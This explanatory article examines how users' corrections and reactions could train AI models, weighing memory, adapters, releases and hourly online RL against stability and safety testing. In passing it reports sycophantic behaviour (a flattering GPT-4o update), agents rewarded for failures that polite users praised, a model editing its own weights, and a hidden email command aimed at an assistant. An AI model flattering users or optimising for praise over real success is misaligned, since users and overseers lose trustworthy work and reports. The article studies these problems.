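# Improving AI models through their users: the arguments and the engineering tradeoffs

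## How a user's correction can reach a model

User-driven improvement of an AI model is any process by which what users say or do changes how the model behaves later. Most of these models are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. People often correct them, by pressing a thumbs-down button or by explaining what the answer should have been. Most of those corrections have no lasting effect. Developers usually leave a released model unchanged until they replace it with a new version, so the same mistake can recur. Some developers and researchers think this wastes the best available evidence of where a model fails. Others value a model that stays the same, because people can test it once and then know what they are using.

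### What training changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs become useful. The model relies on its weights for everything it can do without consulting notes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, which a developer can test, release or restore.

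Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to show the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of the model's attempts a number (the reward signal), and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well, so no example answers are needed. Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, went through a fairly typical sequence. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes how the company took Kimi K2.5, an open model whose weights others can build on, continued its pretraining on code-heavy material, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

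The scoring rule strongly affects what a model learns from users' responses. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) considers a hypothetical reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, showing it earns an average reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.25. A model trained to maximize this reward will therefore tend to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, even though nobody programmed that threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and includes other factors, such as the size of the suggestion.

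The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarises the cycle most developers follow as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the weights stop changing, so testers evaluate the same model that users will get. The evaluation can also stop a release. According to Zvi's *AI #188*, OpenAI pulled what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not act as its developers intended. A deployed model learns nothing from talking to users. The developer may store a user's thumbs-down, but the weights stay the same until work on the next version begins.

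### Five places a correction can go

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for code that opens a spreadsheet. The assistant writes a call to `load_table`, a function from a popular library (a package of ready-made code). The program crashes because the library's maintainers removed that function a few months after the assistant's training ended. The programmer tells the assistant that `read_table` has replaced `load_table`, and the assistant fixes the line. What happens to the correction after that depends on where the assistant's developer has arranged to send it.

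**The current conversation.** The correction is already in the text of the session, which the software feeds back into the model with each new message, up to a limit called the context window. The assistant will therefore probably use `read_table` for the rest of the session. Researchers call this in-context learning. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments), which leaves room for very long sessions. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel is not persuaded by the optimistic argument that nobody would need to change the model's weights if six months of experience in a job could fit into the window. Patel thinks the laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. With today's assistants, the correction disappears when the programmer opens a new session, unless something else has saved it.

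The assistant's software can save a correction in the **user's memory** as a note, such as "this project uses `read_table`", and add it to the input of later sessions. Anthropic's Claude remembers facts about its users in roughly this way, using a separate database. This doesn't change the model's weights, though people often describe it as the model learning. AI Engineer's textbook chapter *Continual Learning* recommends asking of any reported gain which part of the system was free to change. Its example is the Continual Learning Bench, whose first version compared ways of keeping conversations, notes and retrieved memories but included no method that updates weights.

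**The user's own adapter.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model whose original weights stay fixed. In the best-known technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the extra weights are small matrices added alongside the original ones. Transformer estimates that one adapter is about the size of a short phone video, so a provider can store many. A single remark about `read_table` gives little to train on, so a provider would normally wait for a batch of corrections, more often from a whole company than from one person. After training, the assistant would prefer the new function without needing a note in its input. Training so few weights takes little compute, but AI Engineer also points out that other behavior may still get worse.

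**The shared model's next release.** The developer gathers reports from all users, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes an early stage in training the model behind its Copilot assistant, intended partly to make the model use recent versions of programming interfaces, which is what our programmer needs. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow. For a related feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models and evaluates them. The new version may get `read_table` right because the new training data include the library's new manual, even if nobody used the programmer's correction. It is hard to tell from outside whether the manual or the correction was responsible.

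Jain wrote in September 2025 that most developers released a named model every few months. Releases have since become more frequent, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart in September 2026 (Last Week in AI, 2026). But readers can infer little from a release date about when the developer stopped collecting data, and it is still reasonable to guess that any particular correction will take months to reach a model.

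**The shared model within hours.** *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor converts users' reactions to its Composer model into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result and can ship a new checkpoint about every five hours. Much of what a correction says is lost in the process. This kind of training uses a score for what the assistant did, so the programmer's sentence about `read_table` mainly lowers the score for using `load_table`. The signal is also noisy enough to need large batches, so one complaint changes the weights very little until other users run into the same error.

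| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How fast it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the context window | One user, in one session | At once | Start a new session |
| User's memory | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | One user, or a team that shares notes | From the next session | Delete the note |
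| User's own adapter | Until the provider retrains or removes the adapter | One user or one company | After a training run, once there are enough corrections | Detach the adapter; the original model is intact |
| Shared model's next release | As long as later training preserves it | Everyone who uses the new version | Usually months | Return to the previous release or train another |
| Shared model within hours | Until a later update overwrites it | Everyone who uses the model | Hours | Restore an earlier checkpoint and lose what the model has learned since |

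The sharpest difference in the table is between text and weights. If a stored note is wrong or harmful, someone can find it and delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that nobody knows how to reliably remove the same content once training has spread it across a model's weights. Restoring an old checkpoint works, but it removes the good corrections along with the bad. Training on new material can also damage older skills, because they depend on the same weights. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. An adapter limits these problems because its owner can remove it, but it also limits the benefit, so the programmer's colleagues at other companies still get `load_table`.

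### Three decisions that people run together

Disputes about learning from users often treat as one issue what are really three decisions:

1. Should users be able to report a model's errors?
2. Should those reports train the model?
3. Should that training run without a person approving each change?

A developer can use people's reports to improve a product without training a model on them. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists several other uses for a failure, including a corrected instruction and a regression test, which checks that an old mistake has not returned. For the retired function, the developer could test whether each future version still uses `load_table` when asked to open a spreadsheet.

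Separating these decisions also shows which of them each argument applies to. Transformer warns that if a model updated every time it received feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist. This is a serious objection to training automatically on unfiltered reports, a weaker one to training on reports that staff have screened, and no objection to a reporting button. Evidence that users notice errors developers miss is a reason to collect reports, and perhaps to train on them, but it does not show that updates should be released without review. The concern that safety test results stop applying as a model keeps changing is mostly relevant to the decision about approval, because an approval step gives testers a fixed version to examine.

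Companies can also blur the distinction between people shaping a model's training and people reviewing its updates. Trajectory is a startup that retrains open models on feedback from its customers' users. One of its founders, Michael Elabd, said that human involvement makes this approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. The involvement the company advertises consists of lawyers, doctors and other experts defining what a good answer is. That is valuable, but an update could still go live without anyone looking at it. In Cursor's account, Jackson and colleagues describe tests that each checkpoint has to pass, but do not say whether an engineer also approves it.

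### Practice in late 2026

Users can correct every mainstream assistant within a conversation, and stored memory is common, but the standard way to change a shared model is still to release a new version. Gradient Flow expects cheap, reversible methods to spread first, such as saved memories and revised instructions approved by a person, and says they are already in use. Some feedback also passes through employees. OpenAI's deployment subsidiary has placed roughly 150 engineers at customers' sites, and its chief technology officer described a feedback loop in which they spot weaknesses and pass improvements back to research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches $2.5 billion "Frontier Company" to embed 6,000 AI engineers*.

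Only a few products regularly update a model's weights using data from their users. Customers can easily train adapters, for example for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform, but a customer who trains one and never updates it still has a fixed model. Trajectory, by contrast, periodically retrains a client's model on failures from daily use, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). For Decagon, which builds customer-service assistants, the most informative failures are conversations that the assistant abandoned and passed to a human operator. Trajectory opened its platform to the public in November 2026. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning loop, but that figure includes companies that change only memory or instructions.

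The newest relevant launch by a large company came from Microsoft on 17 November. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reported that Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, now helps customers set up learning loops, in which each improvement becomes the baseline for the next. Experts can rate and comment on records of what an AI agent did, though this feature is still in preview. Customers can also apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data. These tools are for a customer's own systems, so Cursor's Tab and Composer are still the clearest examples of publicly shared models that learn from everyone who uses them.

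The leading laboratories have not done the same with their flagship models. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and no leading laboratory appears to have announced a change since. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) covers November launches by Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which were new named models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, or features for agents and developers.

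Models built to keep learning are still at the research stage. Google's Nested Learning method lets some parts of a network change quickly while others stay almost fixed. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that a prototype called Hope beat a standard design on tests of language and common-sense reasoning. The versions of Hope that Google tested had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the publication Transformer notes that the tests did not cover learning new skills in real use.

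In an experiment published on 16 November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded practice problems in mathematics and a workspace with the training tools switched off. In its best session, the model's edits raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Three smaller versions either made no edits or broke themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

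## The case for models that users can improve

People who want users to improve AI models usually make some combination of five arguments. Some of these show only that a developer needs a good way to receive complaints. Others support an assistant that adapts to one person or company, but changing a model that everyone shares needs more justification. Several people who make these arguments have also founded or funded companies that sell this kind of learning, which is a reason to check how much each argument supports.

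### Knowledge that exists only on the job

The most common argument runs like this:

1. Much of what a model needs to know to do a job well exists only where people do that job, so no central training set contains it.
2. A fixed model can't retain this knowledge, so it repeats a mistake however often someone corrects it.
3. Models should therefore learn from the people who use them.

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, who study reinforcement learning, defend a very general version of the first premise, which they call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the investment firm's website, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a model of it is always an approximation that needs updating. (Sequoia also led Trajectory's $45 million funding round.)

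In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues from experience that models don't improve on the job as people do. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, but rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and kept hiring human editors, who got better as they noticed what the audience liked. Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong, which would fail however good the notes were.

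The writer Gwern Branwen (2026) argues in *Guardian Angels* that users learn not to bother correcting a frozen model, because the time they spend doesn't prevent later errors. If corrections lasted, users would have more reason to make them, because they would have fewer errors left to fix.

The second premise is true of a model's weights, but less clearly true of the product around them. A saved note can stop an assistant from calling `load_table` again. Patel replies that notes leave out too much, and gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which would often undo an improvement after summarizing a long session because the summary had dropped the reason for it. That was one user's experience in mid-2025, but memory is still clumsy. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of 2026, criticizes Claude's memory for leading it to add irrelevant remarks,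 such as how a question about fruit flies bears on the user's job search.

I think the bigger gap is between the premises and the conclusion.

The more local the knowledge is, the weaker the case for putting it into a shared model. `read_table` is the right function for every user of the library, but one accounts team's preference for American dates would be a mistake almost anywhere else. So the argument mainly supports memory or an adapter for a person or company. It supports changing the shared model only for corrections that hold generally, and the developer can often get those from a new manual.

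Learning from one user is also technically hard. A model needs far more examples than a person does, and Patel pointed out in June 2026 that Cursor's Tab model uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn one thing, which edits people accept. Patel knew of no released model that learned different things for different users. Learning from a whole company is more promising. According to UA.News, Harvey and Rogo already use Trajectory's platform to train open models further for legal and financial work.

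### How much the missing ability matters

Researchers call the ability to keep learning without losing old skills continual learning, and they disagree about how badly models need it. In 2025 Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the gap was serious, according to Transformer. In a November 2025 interview on Patel's show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

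Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, and its researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. Anthropic sells fixed models, so it has a commercial interest in this question too.

By February 2026 Amodei was also arguing on the Dwarkesh Podcast that continual learning may not be necessary. He said that training gives a model broad skills, and that the context window gives it a weaker, shorter-lived form of learning on the job. A million words of context would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the existing code already records most of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model was learning in minutes what takes an employee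 months. He said a sufficiently capable model could learn the job of Patel's video editor by studying past interviews, audience comments and the history of edits, and by asking the staff questions.

Amodei and Patel therefore disagree about how much of a job's unwritten knowledge a model can reconstruct from records, and about whether the result fits in the context window. Long contexts take a lot of memory. Patel puts the working memory of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, at 320 kilobytes per token, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. Amodei regards long context as an engineering problem. Patel accepts that compression helps, but doubts that anyone can store years of experience this way.

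Others think the question gets too much attention. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from continual learners, according to the publication Transformer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that even models stuck near their 2025 level would transform the economy, because people would reorganize work around what the models can do.

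With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong, at least if a solution means a flagship model that learns lasting skills from its users. Patel's forecast for the year, as readers quote it on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, was that laboratories would release something they called continual learning, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. So far, mostly startups use the label. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the current practice as putting text files into an agent's context at the right moment. Amodei gave continual learning a "good chance" of arriving within a year or two, a period that ends in early 2028. The claim that models could become very useful without it has held up better. The agent swarms essay calls agents' capabilities immense, though it rates their judgement below an intern's in many areas of software engineering.

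### Who adapts to whom

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, objects that when a model can't change, users have to adapt to it and spend their time rewording requests until one works. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that Hooker calls this "prompt acrobatics" and notes that prompts often stop working when a new version arrives. Hooker's startup, Adaption Labs, aims to make such prompting unnecessary.

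The complaint that new versions break prompts also counts against the conclusion, because a model that changed every few hours could break them more often. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that developers rely on static weights to build trust, since something that worked yesterday should work today. He worries that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Hooker could reply that a model that understood people properly would not need such delicate prompts. That may be true of phrases like "think step by step", but people also reword requests because they are still working out what they want, and a model can't do that for them however much it learns.

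Adaption's methods change the system's behaviour without changing the main model's weights. One method, which Hooker calls on-the-fly merging, picks from a collection of small adapters according to the question. Another, dynamic decoding, adjusts the probabilities of the model's possible outputs to suit the task. So even someone who accepts the whole argument has no reason yet to retrain the shared model on users' reactions.

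Investors have repeated the argument with fewer qualifications. Emergence Capital, which led Adaption's $50 million round, argues in *Adaptable AI for an Adapting World* that AI which works in practice "can't stay frozen". Mozilla Ventures, another backer, promises performance gains of 5 to 20 times from broadly similar techniques in *Everything Intelligent Adapts*, but the essay doesn't name a task on which anyone measured the gains.

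### An assistant that takes one person's side

Gwern makes a more radical proposal, to train a model on one person so that it could learn what that person values and act accordingly. General chatbots, on this view, reflect an average of many people's preferences and the commercial interests of their owners. Gwern calls the personal model a "guardian angel" and the person it serves its "principal".

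The developer starts with a model pretrained on data that is as varied as possible, then trains it on the principal's emails, notes and chat logs. As new text arrives, the developer keeps making small updates, a technique called dynamic evaluation. When the model's predictions of what the principal would want are uncertain, it queries the principal and trains on the answer. The developer can detect this uncertainty by running several slightly different copies of the model and checking where their outputs differ. The questions should be frequent at first, then fall to a few hard ones a day.

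Gwern also expects a security benefit. A general chatbot has to take instructions from almost anyone, so an attacker can hide a command in an email. A model with one person's habits in its weights would be less likely to send that person's passwords to a stranger. Gwern presents this as speculation, and nobody has yet shown it for a guardian angel.

Other companies see a market for closer personalization. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes First Person Labs, whose founders think models can go well beyond the details ChatGPT stores and the notes Claude Code keeps on users' preferences. Gwern dismisses most existing memory features as lists of simple facts, such as the city where someone lives.

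The guardian angel would be expensive. Gwern estimates that dynamic evaluation costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and suggests designing for a price above $1,000 a month. There is also little evidence for it. In summer 2026 Gwern was exploring a prototype, a model with fewer than 100 billion weights trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing. The prototype would show promise if it could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay that Gwern would publish without heavy revision. Gwern concedes that models often use a document better when it is in the context window than when they have been trained on it, and hopes to narrow the gap by having the model paraphrase and question what it reads.

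An assistant that predicts a person well may still serve them badly. If someone often sends furious emails at midnight, their assistant might become excellent at writing those emails. Gwern wants the assistant to help its user develop, but also wants no outside rules steering it, which leaves the user's own judgement as the only check. People's approval is an unreliable guide to their interests, as OpenAI found with a flattering update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025. An assistant that faithfully copied a malicious person's values would be worse than an average chatbot. Gwern says the proposal does not solve AI alignment in general.

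Who owns the system also matters. Transformer reports that Lambert compares a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's AI to social media feeds and, given companies' current incentives, would rather the public did not have the option. Gwern would address this with encrypted servers and a company whose founders keep control. Gwern has founded such a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, and so has a stake in the idea. The argument supports only personal adaptation, because if averaging people's preferences is the problem, training one shared model on everybody's reactions would make it worse.

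### Who holds the feedback

Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with power over the shared models. In *The future of open human feedback*, they argue that AI needs an open alternative because people's feedback on conversations is central to improving and steering language models, and the leading laboratories collect most of it and keep it private. Hooker is one of the paper's twenty authors.

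They look for workable practices in open-source software, citizen science and peer production, where many contributors build something together. Their proposal centres on specialized models that give people a reason to take part. For example, speakers of a neglected language might correct a model built for that language because they want to use it. Their corrections would improve that model and go into a general pool that other developers could train on.

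The main obstacle is sustaining participation. Contributors and the people who train the specialized models both need a continuing benefit, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues emphasize feedback loops that reward both groups. Even a large, active pool of contributions might not be representative, since people with time to contribute could be as unusual as a laboratory's staff. Conversations also contain private details, and a system open to everyone is open to saboteurs. If those problems prove manageable, the argument supports creating a public reporting channel and giving more developers the means to change shared models. It doesn't require any model to change continuously, because developers could use the pooled contributions to train ordinary fixed releases.

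Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, published in November 2026, makes a commercial version of the argument. It warns that if a few owners control a single superintelligence, its blind spots will become the world's. Noeri, founded by Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, has raised $110 million to help companies build specialized AIs that learn from the companies' own corrections, and it promises customers that these systems will remain entirely theirs. That would spread control from a few laboratories to many businesses, but the feedback would stay just as private.

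Choi also warned an audience at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that keep learning, according to Transformer. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, raises the same problem for alignment methods, many of which assume a single static model. Noeri partly addresses the problem. Its system explains proposed improvements and passes them to the customer's specialists for approval, Inc. Russia reports. Choi says an earlier system beat GPT-5 on one research group's tasks, but the company has not published independent comparisons.

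### Faults that testers miss

Real users bring tasks that a developer's staff didn't think to test, and simulated users only partly fill this gap. Part of Patel's complaint about discarded data is that only deployment reveals the mistakes a model makes in real work.

Users are more likely than testers to encounter rare faults because they run many more tasks. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that a test of *n* independent tasks triggers it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of triggering a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. At Cursor Tab's volume of 400 million requests a day, the same fault would occur about 4,000 times.

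The advantage shrinks as the common faults are found. In a forecast that readers quote on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand much less. One reader replies that in fields such as research, even the billionth copy of a model might encounter something new. Both could be right, since some jobs are far more varied than others.

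Either way, developers should make faults easy to report. A fault that affects everyone may also justify repairing the shared model, but the repair can wait for a tested release unless the harm is urgent. Of those 4,000 daily failures, the developer will hear only about the ones that somebody recognizes and reacts to.

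## What users' reactions reveal about a model's errors

Before developers can train on a reaction, they usually have to turn it into a label, which is often a number for how good the model's answer was. Some users supply the number themselves by pressing a thumbs-up. That is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, and so is a written correction. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from what the user does next, such as keeping, editing or abandoning the answer. (Researchers who study chat logs often use "implicit" more broadly, for anything a user types in passing, even a blunt complaint.)

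### From a reaction to a label

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used people's follow-up messages to train a reward model, which predicts how well users would receive a new answer. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between GPT models and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Another language model sorted each follow-up message into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It labelled a message neutral whenever the evidence was weak. The researchers discarded the neutral cases and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 labelled answers for training.

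Some of the labels were biased against refusals, because people complain when a model refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in only 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with them. But the corrections also reduced how often it preferred the helpful answer to a harmless request, from 97% to 72%. A few hundred labels can apparently change a model's preferences substantially if they all favor the same kind of response.

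### How often people react

Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains run from 4% to around 90%, mostly because researchers count different things.

- Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of 38,992 conversations with feedback out of 1.02 million, or just under 4%.
- *WildFeedback* (2024) leaves out conversations with only one exchange, where the user had no chance to respond. It reports feedback in 12.8% of the remaining 148,715, with 13,582 dissatisfied conversations and 5,447 satisfied ones.
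- Peng and colleagues counted single messages. Of 10,000 follow-ups, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no opinion.
- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They count rephrasing a request, or asking for something the answer left out, as negative feedback.

The last figure comes from a tiny sample, but it suggests that automatic methods miss a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same kind of data, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

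Researchers disagree on whether users are mostly pleased. In WildChat, open complaints outnumber open praise by 17 to 1. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a classifier labeled more than four times as many interactions good as bad by July 2025. The two studies had different users and gave the classifier different instructions. The task is also hard for people. Chatterji and colleagues' human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the classifier agreed with the majority even less, at 0.14. The annotators saw the user's messages but not the model's answers. Neither ratio is strong evidence of how often the model was right.

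Product design may cause part of the shortage. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Typical comments in real logs are as vague as "wrong". In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback with an interface built to lower these barriers than with ChatGPT.

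### What each kind of reaction is worth

| Reaction | How common it is | What it can tell the developer | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Only when someone volunteers one | Good or bad, without a reason | The user dislikes the product, the tone or the company |
| Written correction | Fairly common in chat, very common in coding | What went wrong, and sometimes the right answer | The user is mistaken or has changed their mind |
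| Edit | Common wherever the model produces a draft | What the user wanted instead | The change is a matter of taste or a new plan |
| Accepted suggestion | Available for every suggestion | The output looked good enough to keep | The user didn't check it |
| Rephrased request | Common in longer conversations | The first answer missed something | The first request was unclear |
| Silence | Follows the last answer in every conversation | Almost nothing on its own | The user was satisfied, gave up or went to lunch |

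Ratings are the easiest reactions to turn into labels, but they failed an early test in a real product. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied one- to five-star ratings that Spanish-speaking eBay shoppers gave to translations of English product titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts didn't agree much with each other either. One translated title, for bean seeds, got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The shoppers may have been judging the photo, the beans or the whole purchase. Training the translation system directly on the star ratings worked no better than training it on the same ratings randomly shuffled.

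Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the system for using the shopper's search words. A score for how well the titles matched searches rose from 46 to 68. A system trained on the same translations without the reward reached 63, so much of the gain came from training on product titles. The reward mainly taught the system which words shoppers use, and it made almost no difference on a standard measure of translation quality.

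An edit can contain the right answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent collects edits from programmers who use its code-completion tool. The software records the code on either side of the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished with that spot, and treats whatever is now in the gap as the correct completion. Another model trims it to the length of a single suggestion. After Tencent trained its completion model on this data, programmers accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%. Dong and colleagues argue that the method works because programmers are responsible for the result and so keep editing until it is correct. In our outdated-function example, the finished code would contain `read_table`, which a thumbs-down would not.

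The improvement at Tencent was in acceptance, though, and people accept things for more than one reason. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The programmers kept about 59% of the agents' code in the versions they saved. They kept 65% when the agent wrote practically everything and 56% when the person and the agent shared the writing. But the code from the first kind of session also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, according to an automated scanner. The researchers note that people may have kept more of this code because it was better or because they looked at it less carefully. If a developer rewards a model for writing code that people keep, the model will learn from both kinds of acceptance.

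In these sessions, Claude Code users pushed back in writing after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar however much of the code the agent wrote. These users were early adopters who had chosen to share their logs, so other programmers may complain less.

Complaints contain more information than ratings, but that information isn't always easy to use. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the user's complaint, had it rewrite the failed answer, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Compared with training on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaint, this gave better results in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse results in all four on a test of longer, harder ones. One possible reason for the worse results is that training a model to guess what people left unsaid makes it follow clear instructions less closely. Some users also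 praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, so positive reactions weren't always a sign of a good answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train directly on users' follow-up messages without labeling them.

### How much politeness it takes to spoil the data

The value of praise depends on how often the model fails and how often users praise its failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks, and users praise 90% of the successes but also, out of politeness, 30% of the failures. Out of every 100 tasks, they will praise 18 successes and 24 failures. If the developer trains on everything that users praised, only 18 of the 42 examples, or 43%, will show the agent doing the job properly.

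In general, if the agent succeeds at a rate *s*, and users praise a fraction *t* of successes and a fraction *f* of failures, the share of praised attempts that really succeeded is

*st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

This share is called precision. If false praise falls from 30% to 3% in the example, the precision becomes 0.18/(0.18 + 0.024), or 88%.

Before anyone reacts, the odds that an attempt succeeded are 1 to 4. Praise multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, which is 3 in the first case and 30 in the second. If this ratio stays the same, the amount of praise doesn't affect precision, so collecting more reactions from equally polite users gives the developer more bad examples along with the good ones.

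The same politeness does much less damage to a better agent. If the agent succeeded on 80% of tasks and users still thanked it for 30% of its failures, 92% of the praised attempts would be successes. If it succeeded on only 10%, the share would be 25%. This risks a downward spiral, because bad examples make the agent worse and a worse agent gets thanked for more failures.

### Training on reactions every night

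Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, looked for this kind of decline over a much longer period than most experiments cover. The study used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, each with a trainable adapter. A model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge, which could be a rule or a model, then picked the attempts that seemed good enough to learn from. Each night, training adjusted the adapter so that the model would imitate those attempts and some from recent days. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, the longest for a year.

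Most of them took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy what a user asks for. Regular exams scored the agent from 0 to 100 on 50 purchases it had never practised. The smaller model started at about 13. The first experiment compared four judges, with five runs for each (one crashed), and a model that never trained:

| How the judge picked attempts | Average score on day 14 |
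|---|---|
| The shop's true score | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without any mistakes | 42 |
| The model's opinion of its own work | 27 |
| The model's opinion after hearing the user | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 after a week, or 45 if they also received the user's feedback, but all of them then declined. Kongsilp also ran the version with user feedback five more times, for a year each, and those runs finished at an average of 5. A single run given the true score finished at 61. Three alternative adapter designs, meant to protect what the model had already learned, didn't stop the decline.

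Kongsilp then built a separate model, called the "feedback sense", to interpret users' reactions. It received the user's request and reaction, but not the agent's actions. It classified each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and only attempts that met with approval became training examples. Its weights stayed fixed during each run, so training the agent couldn't corrupt the model that graded it.

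The first version learned from Peng and colleagues' WildChat labels. The simulated user at this stage was blunt and said "perfect" only when the purchase was exactly right. After 14 days the agents averaged 40, compared with 16 for agents that judged themselves after hearing the user, but there were so few runs that the difference could be due to chance. In separate checks, when a user warmly thanked the agent for a failed attempt, this version treated the thanks as full praise.

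The second version learned from reactions in six datasets, labelled by a larger model, and from invented examples of sarcasm, hedging and polite unhappiness. Kongsilp also made the simulated users more lifelike, so they sometimes gave up politely or moved on without a word. Three of the five runs collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, each having learned from one to three polite goodbyes. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the feedback sense gave the attempt its top score.

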